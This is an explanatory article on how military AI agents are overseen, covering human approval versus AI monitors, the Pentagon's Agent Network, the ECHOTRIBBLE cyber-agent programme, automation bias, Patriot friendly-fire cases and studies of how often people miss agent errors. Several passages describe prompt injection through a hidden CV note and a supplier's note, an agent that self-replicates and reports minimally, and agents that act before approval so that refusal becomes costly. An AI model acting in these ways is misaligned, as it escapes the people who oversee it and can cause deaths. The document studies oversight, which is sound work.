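# Human checking and AI supervision of military AI agents

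## Military AI agents and the two ways of overseeing them

Military AI agents are software systems that search intelligence, help plan operations and propose targets for armed forces, working through many steps without an instruction for each. They make mistakes, and a mistake about a target can kill the wrong people. Armed forces can guard against this in two broad ways. A person can check what an agent proposes before it takes effect, or the agent can act on its own while other AI systems direct, check or stop it. Armed forces already face this choice. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, launched Agent Network, a programme of AI agents that scan intelligence and present options, including targets, to commanders.

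### What makes a system an agent

Armed forces automated parts of fighting long before language models existed. A naval mine explodes when a ship passes close enough to trip its sensor. The Phalanx gun on American warships can track an incoming missile and fire at it without a further order, once the crew has switched it to automatic. In both cases, engineers fixed in advance which input leads to which action. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which brought in machine learning software to pick out vehicles and people in drone video for an analyst to look at. Chat models came later, and Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a proposal from the contractor Scale AI, liken them to clever junior staffers who can draft a memo but cannot carry out a complex task.

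An AI agent is an AI model joined to tools, memory and a control loop, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. In outline, the model receives a goal and picks a next step, and the surrounding software carries out that step by calling a tool, such as a database search, a request to move a drone or a short program. The result goes into memory, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit. Nobody writes the sequence of steps beforehand, which makes agents useful in situations that no engineer foresaw but also makes them hard to check. Two runs at the same goal can take different steps, and a reviewer who sees only the final proposal sees little of how the agent reached it.

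People disagree about how much agents can be trusted to do. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. Sikka argued in July 2025 that a language model performs only a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it must go wrong on tasks that need more. His argument applies to a model working without tools. An agent can pass a calculation to an ordinary program, which is a large part of the reason people give models tools.

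Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) raise a more practical objection in *AI Command and Staff*. Experiments with staff officers at the US Army War College showed that language models lacked reliable calculation, real geospatial reasoning and lasting memory, and agents use the same kind of model for long sequences of tasks that depend on all three. They acknowledge that the technology has since advanced. One of their wargames, in July 2025, used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so their findings are more useful for deciding what to test than for judging what current agents can do.

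### Command and the kill chain

In command and control (C2), a commander exercises authority over forces by setting the aim, assigning tasks and adjusting them as events unfold. Wilcox and Metcalf explain that US Army doctrine divides this work into an "art of command" and a "science of control". The art consists of judgement, experience and leadership. The science covers the staff procedures, information systems and communication networks that help a commander understand a situation and get orders carried out.

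AI agents do staff work, which is part of control. But staff work also shapes command, because commanders choose among the options their staff prepares. Wilcox and Metcalf fear that an army intent on perfecting control with AI will let the art of command decline.

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a possible target to assessing the result of a strike. American officers usually list six: find (detect something), fix (locate it), track (follow it), target (decide whether to hit it and with what), engage (strike) and assess (see what the strike did). An agent can work on any of these steps.

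Much of the American kill chain already runs through the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that Palantir develops and that grew out of Project Maven. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), it combines sensor and intelligence feeds in a single interface, where users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that, by defense officials' account, Maven helped American forces find and strike over 2,000 separate targets during the first four days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, or about one target every three minutes. Some 5,500 Marines used the system in a single month last summer, and since 1 October 2026 a new licence has let every Marine command open accounts.

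### Who has to act before a strike happens

For example, a brigade might expect an enemy to force a river crossing at night. Its commander gives a group of agents the goal of watching three possible crossing points and proposing a strike if a crossing begins. One agent reads cheap acoustic sensors along the bank. When they register engine noise, it sends a drone with a better camera, a technique that Tadross and Jonker call cross-cueing. A second agent compares the drone's pictures with images of enemy bridging equipment, and a third searches the map for houses, hospitals and friendly troops. The last agent pairs the target with a weapon and writes a proposal to strike the vehicles and pontoons at the northern bend within four minutes, using artillery that is in range.

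"Human in the loop" means that an action does not happen until a person approves it. For example, a proposed strike appears on an officer's screen, and the guns do not fire until she accepts it. If she has left the desk, or jamming has cut the link, there is no strike. Law and doctrine (for US forces, the targeting doctrine of April 2026) govern who may approve and on what grounds. The definition requires only approval, so an officer who accepts every proposal within two seconds, without reading it, is still in the loop.

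With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person who is watching steps in. The same officer now sees a countdown, and the artillery fires at the end of it unless she cancels. She has the same screen and the same information as before, but the strike now goes ahead if she does nothing. Jamming that would have prevented the strike with her in the loop now lets it happen.

Under AI supervision, agents act without a person approving each action, while another AI system directs them, checks them or can stop them. This supervising AI may be an orchestrator, which splits a mission into tasks and assigns them to agents, or a monitor, which reviews agents' actions and flags or blocks some of them. At the river, a monitor compares the proposal with limits that the commander set in the afternoon, such as no fire within 500 metres of the hospital and no more than six strikes before dawn. If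 the proposal fits the limits, the guns fire, and the officer may learn of it from the log. Even if she is watching and can halt everything with a button, this is still AI supervision, because no strike needs her approval.

Somebody also has to decide what the guns do if the monitor crashes. Engineers can make them hold fire or keep operating, and the term "AI supervision" doesn't specify which, so two armies could use it for systems that respond to a crash in opposite ways.

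A key theme of Scale AI's plan for military agents, as Tadross and Jonker present it, is moving the human commander from in the loop to on the loop. Scale sells such systems, so its preference for this move is weak evidence that the move is wise, but decent evidence of what the industry is offering.

### Autonomy belongs to a function

It makes more sense to ask which of a machine's functions run without a person than to call the whole drone or weapon autonomous, as people often do. The drone at the river takes off, picks a route, avoids trees and returns to charge with nobody at the controls, but if it carries a missile, it may still need an officer's approval to fire. It would then be autonomous in navigation and have a human in the loop for engagement. Calling the whole drone autonomous would hide the most important fact, that a person must approve firing.

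MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the commander of US Army Cyber Command, has a task force assess for each task whether an agent may act alone or a person must review its work. Staff monitor the agents' performance, retrain them where necessary and gradually give them more freedom. Eubank said that, as of October 2026, all of the work still had a human in the loop.

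By contrast, the same command has also asked industry for an agent that "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to a project page. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), drawing on documents that The Intercept uncovered, describes the programme, code-named ECHOTRIBBLE. The agent would enter an adversary's network, find targets, copy itself onto nearby computers, disable its targets and then delete itself. Operators could set triggers in advance for what to attack and where, but the agent would send minimal reports back to the Army. With so little information, they could not approve each action or veto it in time, so they would be neither in the loop nor on it. The article does not mention an AI supervising the agent instead. It is unknown whether a working tool exists.

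The same headquarters can review its agents' work every day and also look to buy an agent that would run with almost no human involvement. An outsider therefore learns little from a general claim that an army "keeps humans in the loop" without knowing which functions the claim covers.

### Agent Network

Agent Network is the clearest current case of agents entering the kill chain. It began as one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. The memorandum says the project covers battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and calls for a first demonstration by users within six months. It also says the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people intend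 it to do.

The Department of War publicly launched Agent Network on 25 June. Its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the work with three regional commands, for the Pacific, for Europe and for Central and South America. The programme builds on Palantir's C2 software, and a newer company, Lumbra, supplies AI orchestration technology. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes the aim as embedding agents in C2 systems such as Maven. Perez reports for MeriTalk that the first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that the department wants one common network of agents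 instead of separate tools that each unit builds.

According to the official statement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. This clearly describes a human in the loop for the strike itself, but it is less clear about selection. Suppose the sensors at the river pick up forty vehicles and the agents put three of them on the commander's screen. The commander picks one. He has selected the target in the official sense, but the agents have already dropped thirty-seven candidates that he never saw. The statement covers the final choice but leaves room for a great deal of machine selection before it. The department's language also varies, and Perez reports that it speaks of keeping people in "supervisory roles", a phrase that would fit a human on the loop just as well.

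Orchestration software lets one system combine both kinds of oversight. The launch statement does not explain how Lumbra's technology works, but an orchestrator usually decides which agent searches which feed, in what order, and what to do with the results. It could do all of this without human approval, and the officer would only accept or reject a strike at the end. Other designs would have no central orchestrator. A US research call, *HR001126S0010 Amendment 01*, treats centralised orchestration as brittle and seeks collectives of varied agents that coordinate among themselves on long missions in contested environments "while remaining under control".

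Little public information is available on how far fielding has progressed. A CDAO page describes a phased plan, launched with Indo-Pacific Command, that starts with a framework for agents and deploys "initial targeting agents within the first year". This suggests that the June launch began development rather than delivering a finished tool. In November 2026 the office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes continue unchanged. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports that experts urged the Pentagon to tell the public more about the office, as it used to.

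Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that there are already more than 100,000 custom agents outside the targeting programme, on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. Most of these presumably do office work, but an intelligence security official with no direct part in Agent Network told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

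Britain, like the United States, wants to move faster from detection to decision. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 committed the country to a Digital Targeting Web, due in 2027, that will connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed services. The project resembles Agent Network more in its aim than in its design, since the plan centres on connecting equipment and treats AI as one component.

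Suppose the vehicles at the northern bend are ambulances, and the agents propose to shell them. A commander choosing between an officer's approval and a monitor's needs to know how likely each is to catch the error. He also needs to know whether a missed error would affect only one strike or be repeated at every crossing where the same software is used. Someone will also have to answer for the deaths, whether that is the officer who approved the strike, the commander who set the limits, or the people who built and approved the system.

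## When a human check is a real decision, and how often people catch errors

The officer at the river can save the ambulances by refusing the strike, but only if she realises they are ambulances. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) states that a system with a human in the loop must let people find unwanted behaviour by an agent and react to it effectively. In practice, the officer needs information that does not all come through the agents, time to use it, the competence to understand it, the authority to refuse, and an action she can still stop. If any of these is missing, her approval has little effect on what happens.

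### What an approver needs

Information is the easiest of the five to overlook. Suppose the officer spends all of her ten minutes studying three drone pictures, a map and the agents' reasoning, and everything fits together. But the agents chose those three pictures from two hundred, and one they left out shows a red cross on a roof. An extra hour would not have helped her, because she would have spent it on the same three pictures. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece, argues that oversight is plausible when people keep their own inputs but may be illusory when they depend on the same inputs as the machine.

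A second source can be more or less independent of the agents. If the officer opens the live drone feed, she no longer relies on the agents' choice of pictures, but an agent still decided where to point the camera. A call to a patrol on the bank would be a more independent check. A second source is useful if it would probably be right when the first is wrong. Another map drawn from the same outdated database doesn't meet that condition, even if it appears on a different screen.

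An agent can also use up the approver's time by doing its own job well. At the river, the chance to strike lasts four minutes. If the agents spend three and a half minutes gathering better pictures, the proposal is stronger, but the officer has only thirty seconds to check it. She has even less time for each proposal if several groups of agents send them at once.

As for competence, an officer may know artillery thoroughly and still be unable to tell an ambulance from a bridging truck in a thermal image. A course on operating the agents would not teach that skill.

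Formal authority to refuse can mean little if an officer accepts with one click but has to explain each refusal in writing, and her commander compares the number of strikes per shift. She may also wonder who will be blamed if she turns down a genuine target and the enemy gets across. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that organisations choose overseers who do not benefit from an approval, and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

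The last condition is that the officer can still stop the action. Nobody can recall a shell once it is fired, but agents can narrow her choice well before then. To get its pictures, an agent may fly the drone low over the far bank and alert the enemy. Another may move the guns forward to a place where they cannot safely wait. Refusing then has much worse consequences than it would have had ten minutes earlier, although no one has fired. In their review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

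### Whether the decision comes before the approval

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that AI agents undermine the information condition so thoroughly that the final approval is no longer where the decision happens. She is a philosopher, and her target is fairly narrow. She means agents built on language models that do data fusion (merging sensor feeds, intercepts and reports into one picture), analyse intelligence or manage a battle. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

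1. These agents take initiative, interpret information, break goals into sub-goals and remember earlier events.
2. In doing so, they settle which evidence a person sees and what a commander's order means in practice.
3. That evidence largely explains why an army strikes one target rather than another.
4. Human judgement is present in the way that policy requires only if it forms a key part of the explanation and justification of the outcome.
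5. So when such agents fuse the data, a person's final approval does not supply the judgement that policy requires.

Her examples illustrate the first two steps, initiative and interpretation. An agent with initiative decides whether it has enough evidence, whether to send another sensor and when to ask a person. Programmers can write a rule about when it must ask, but a language model may interpret that rule. Interpretation lets a commander tell an agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent finds that three cameras picked up a little blue, matching the hostage's clothes, and gives a probable answer. No older system could easily do this, and here the agent, not an analyst, decided that the blue mattered.

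Pursuing a goal involves similar choices. An agent ordered to maintain air superiority over a sector divides that order into smaller tasks and reorders them when a new radar track appears, so it is continually working out what the commander wanted. Its choices also depend on what it remembers. An agent may mark an area as low-threat, then raise its estimate six hours later because new radar data resemble a pattern that came before an ambush. An observer who sees it treat two similar situations differently cannot easily tell whether it remembered something useful or made a mistake.

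The fourth step is the most debatable. Davidovic offers it as a minimum that people who disagree about human control could still accept. States negotiating over autonomous weapons have a draft text calling for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which they want for different reasons, including safety, dignity and the ability to hold someone responsible. She argues that human judgement serves none of these purposes if it isn't a real part of the explanation for why the strike happened. She concedes that philosophers and lawyers dispute what counts as an adequate explanation, and says she means only the factors people would ordinarily mention first.

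Davidovic considers three objections. One is that people already exercise judgement when they build and test an agent, which many policy proposals count as human control. She agrees that people don't have to decide every step. But an agent that keeps revising its sub-goals based on its memory can come to act in ways that neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions would explain. She thinks the earlier judgement then no longer provides human control.

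Someone could also monitor the agents while they work. She calls this a serious objection and says that real oversight of this kind might satisfy some of those who insist on human judgement. However, the agents process too much for a person to follow, so another AI would have to monitor and interpret their work. The person at the top would then judge whether the agents were performing as expected, rather than whether the vehicles are ambulances. She leaves open whether that is good enough.

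The most intuitive objection is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic replies with a case from criminal law. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor, acting in good faith, charges an innocent man. The officer's omission is the important part of the explanation, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. In a summary for the audit firm BABL AI, Davidovic says the agent plays the officer's role on the battlefield.

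I find no reply in her paper to a further objection, which is that human staffs also filter what commanders see.

A colonel who picks one of three options never sees the ones his staff rejected. The staff are human, as is the dishonest policeman in the analogy. By the test in step four, the colonel's judgement would explain the outcome no better than the officer's does at the river, yet few people conclude that armies have always fought without human judgement.

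Davidovic could answer that a human staff's filtering is itself human judgement, by people whom the commander can question and a court can try. That is a good answer, but it implies that the commander's signature was never the main source of human judgement, so the comparison that matters is between agents and staff officers as filters. Agents have some advantages, since software can log every candidate it discards, which is more than a staff officer can remember. But a commander can learn over months that his intelligence chief over-reports tanks, and he has not had time to learn the tendencies of an agent whose model changed last week.

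Her test also considers only strikes that happened, so it misses the strikes that a check prevented. If the officer refuses one proposal in ten because a patrol tells her something the agents missed, those vehicles survive because of the officer's judgement. So the argument is strongest where the approver has only the agents' own selection to rely on. Where the approver has other information, the value of approval depends on how often people catch errors.

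### Automation bias and loss of situation awareness

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and it can affect even people who have everything they need to check it. The officer may have the picture with the red cross in front of her but still see bridging vehicles because the proposal describes them. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with anchoring, in which people who see a machine's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. They also describe approval fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve.

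A different problem is that people lose situation awareness when they stop doing a job and start watching a machine do it. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on and understanding it well enough to act. An officer who plots every vehicle on the map herself might remember that the field hospital asked for transport an hour ago, but if agents do the plotting, she may never have known about the request. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that an operator gets less practice as a machine does more, yet must step in when it fails.

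Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this irony worse, because overseeing them erodes the skills that oversight needs. They also suggest a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, so tired people who approve fluent, confident proposals teach agents to write more of them. This loop is a hypothesis, and the position paper reports no experiment of its own. Some of the supporting evidence, such as brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model, is only distantly related to targeting.

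People might adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents ask users to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, whereas search engines return results for users to judge. That is a reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it does not show that training and experience will fail.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, offered them advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, and the advice concerned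 one aircraft at a time, so the experiment is better evidence about trust in a single recommendation than about oversight of an agent.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no response. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired, in line with their rules of engagement.

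Here people checked before approving the shot, but their evidence was poor. MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot's computers display their conclusions to operators as icons, so the Patriot crew saw a classification rather than the evidence behind it. Their one independent source, the IFF query, failed at the same moment. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment, which had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally.

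The inquiry also blamed the software's settings. In Hansard (2004), a minister said that there was no single cause and that one factor was the wide criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a pilots' forum thread that reproduces the official summary, adds that the board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, given the known threat from Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

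Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* also lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, with less access to the wider picture of the airspace, not that the missile launched itself.

Patriot also shot down a US Navy F-18 during the invasion. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that, according to a later American review, Patriots appear to have hit nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. By that count, 18% of the targets they hit were friendly. In another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

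The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, conducted the review. Its full report is classified, but SpaceNews reports from the public summary that the board thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The board also criticised poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar with other sensors. These identification and sensor problems seem more important in the Tornado case, because the Patriot crew already had a role and would not have learned that the symbol was an aircraft by approving it twice.

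The weakness was not new. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise", and reports that the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. John Hawley, a psychologist who first encountered Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in a 2017 report for CNAS, an American think tank, that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve.

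### The twenty-second approvals

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, reported that Israel had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the target was male. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

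The approval records that might settle this dispute are not public. In a later study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked people to approve or refuse actions by an AI agent. When participants saw only a short description of each action, the median participant took 16.3 seconds, and people approved 55% of the harmful actions. The study does not show what happened in Gaza, but it suggests that approvals this quick, based on this little information, are a weak safeguard.

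### How often people catch an agent's errors

Several experiments have put people in charge of AI agents and counted the errors they missed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They allowed 96 of 238 unwanted actions, a miss rate of 40.3%, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

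These people also chose more carefully when an action looked serious, so they were not accepting everything. Thirty of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Some were probably happy with the phone call, so the miss rate may overstate how many real mistakes they made, though that explanation fits the deletions less well.

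Asking people less often did not help. For a second group, Yan had an AI model screen the actions beforehand, so that participants saw only ten, including all seven unwanted ones. They still approved 46.1% of those seven. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask", and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than the people who reviewed every action individually. The groups differed in several ways, so the reason is unclear, but a commander should not assume that setting rules in advance will make him stricter when requests arrive.

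People are less likely to catch an agent's error when the work appears to have succeeded. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. They readily found defects that made the automatic checks fail. When the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks, they fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks and missed it in the other 43 (61%), although the researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of those 43 tasks, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

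People spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught a hidden defect and 5.8 when they missed it. The extra time may not have caused their success, since finding and repairing a defect naturally takes longer than finding nothing. More tellingly, Dissanayake and colleagues found that successful checkers spent a larger share of their time not typing, which fits with stopping to read and think.

People are worst at catching errors when an attacker has turned the agent against them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent that had been manipulated by a note hidden in a CV. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise AI risks. Deliberate deception is harder to spot than an ordinary mistake, but it is relevant to armies because enemies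 will try to feed false information to their agents.

These results complicate Horowitz and Kahn's finding that knowledge of AI eventually reduces overreliance. Li and colleagues found that technical experts were often more susceptible, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. In the programming study, beginners in Python fixed 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Each of those two groups had only six or seven people, but the result suggests that an army choosing approvers should put knowledge of the targets ahead of knowledge of the software.

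None of these studies used military staff or real targets. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the wider field for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, or on no data at all. A trained targeting officer might do better than these volunteers, but she would also be more tired and under pressure from people who want the strike to go ahead. The miss rates are therefore a reason not to assume that approval works, but they shouldn't be treated as forecasts for any particular headquarters.

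### Designing a better check

The same research contains evidence that a better-designed check catches more errors. Hossain and colleagues studied errors in which each step looks acceptable by itself. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse. At the river, the equivalent would be a proposal to fire on a permitted area with a permitted weapon, based on a picture taken before the ambulances arrived.

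Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions using one of four screens. Half of the proposed actions were harmful.

| What the person saw | Harmful actions approved | Acceptable actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
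| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen added no facts to the log but connected them, showing, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. It did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people using either of the last two screens approved 7 of 30. The last screen can also show only what its tracking software has found.

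The drawbacks of the better screens are clearer when errors are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 proposed strikes are wrong and that officers perform like these volunteers. With the short description, about three wrong strikes would go ahead and officers would refuse eight good ones. With the last screen, about one wrong strike would go ahead, but officers would refuse thirteen or fourteen good ones, and the checking would take 55 minutes instead of 27. Most people would accept the extra refusals and delay to protect a convoy of ambulances, but a commander under attack might not. Real performance could also be worse, because someone who has just seen thirty good proposals in a row may not look hard at the next.

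Feedback seems to help people catch errors. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Some of this improvement may have come from practice. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1-in-11 result involves only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

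Mitchell and colleagues propose several measures that follow the same logic. The officer could record her own identification of the vehicles before seeing the agents' answer, which would prevent anchoring. Organisations could rotate overseers, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI to maintain their skills. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring how people give approvals is a form of workplace surveillance.

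Their most useful proposal for an army is to plant known errors among the agents' outputs and see whether people catch them. An officer's record of approving every proposal looks the same whether her agents are excellent or she has stopped reading. Planted errors show which is the case, and they would give a headquarters its own miss rate instead of one measured on programmers and volunteers. They should be used in exercises first. In a live system, engineers would have to make certain that approving a fake target could never fire a real gun.

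## The case for removing the human from each decision

Better human checks, such as fuller screens and independent identifications, cost time or people. Those who want agents to act without individual approval reply that armies at war will have neither the time nor the people to spare. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Combat will move faster than people can react.
2. Agents will outnumber the people who could check them.
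3. Jamming and damage will cut the links between agents and headquarters.
4. An army that drops the human check will gain an advantage over one that keeps it.
5. So agents must be able to act without a person approving each action.

Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. He added that someone would always take responsibility for deploying the technology. Each claim is true of some decisions in war but not others.

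### Seconds in missile defence, hours in planned strikes

Missile defence can already move too fast for a person to approve each shot. A missile skimming the sea at just under the speed of sound covers roughly 300 metres a second, so a ship that detects it 25 kilometres away has less than a minute and a half to identify it, aim and fire. If six arrive together, no crew can consider each shot separately. Navies therefore let weapons such as the Phalanx gun fire without an order. The Washington Times describes such naval systems as having a human on the loop, because the crew can override them. Missile defence sometimes leaves time for approval, however. Israel's Iron Dome predicts a rocket's path, but a person decides whether to launch an interceptor.

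People tolerate machines firing at missiles for reasons besides speed. The target is usually a fast object over open water, with few civilians nearby, and holding fire may mean losing the ship. Even so, missile defences can kill the wrong people, as Patriot did when it hit the Tornado.

Planned strikes allow more time, because a bridge or a bunker will still be there tomorrow and staff may choose it days ahead. The reported American pace in Iran, one target every three minutes, is the rate for the whole force. Ten teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour for each target, so the shortage would be of staff rather than reaction time. The river crossing falls between the two cases, because four minutes is enough for a person to check a strike if the agents don't use up most of it.

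### What the DASH experiments measured

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), on how much AI could speed up battle management. Software teams, mostly from private companies, built tools for one step of the work, and military battle managers tried them in simulated fights in Las Vegas. In the first experiment, the battle managers fought one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Some of their improvement may therefore have come from practice.

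Two officials gave different figures for the second experiment. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports those from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, and DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports those from Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments. The figures for the third experiment come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

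| Experiment | Task | Speed and number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Work out which actions are possible and permissible | People with tools decided seven times faster and had three times as many valid answers | Machine errors on par with people's |
| Second, according to Claude | Match weapons to targets | People: 3 plans in about 16 minutes. AI: 10 in about 8 seconds | Not all AI plans viable |
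| Second, according to Ohlund | Match weapons to targets | AI 16 times faster, with 30 times as many options | Error rates similar to people's |
| Third | Write plans with several steps | People: about 19 minutes. AI: under a minute | People's plans 48% viable, the best tool's 97% |

Claude's figures imply that the AI was 400 times faster per plan than humans (0.8 seconds against 320), while Ohlund's imply that it was 16 times faster. If humans took 16 minutes, a sixteen-fold gain would cut that to one minute, not eight seconds. The two men were probably timing different things, but neither account specifies what was timed.

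They also seem to disagree about quality, but both could be right, since many of the AI's plans could have been wrong even if it did no worse than the staff. Claude said that the AI's errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future. Ohlund compared the AI's error rate with that of people, who also write plans that would not work. He said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid and that a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

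The contest that produced the third experiment's scores of 97% and 48% was hardly fair. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explains that his team deliberately put the human planners under stress and outside their normal training. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and work with unclassified approximations of their usual data. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97% is the best tool's score, and the published accounts do not give scores for the others. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that a force can carry out.

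The bigger limitation for the argument about human approval is that DASH measured how quickly people and machines write plans, not how quickly people check them. Checking a plan usually takes less time than writing one. If a tool writes a plan in one minute and an officer checks it in two, the process takes three minutes instead of 19, and a person still approves the plan. The seven-fold gain in the first experiment came from people and tools working together.

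DASH does show where the pressure to drop the check will come from. The officer's two minutes were a small part of a twenty-minute process but are two-thirds of a three-minute one. As the tools improve, her commander will increasingly see her as the cause of delay.

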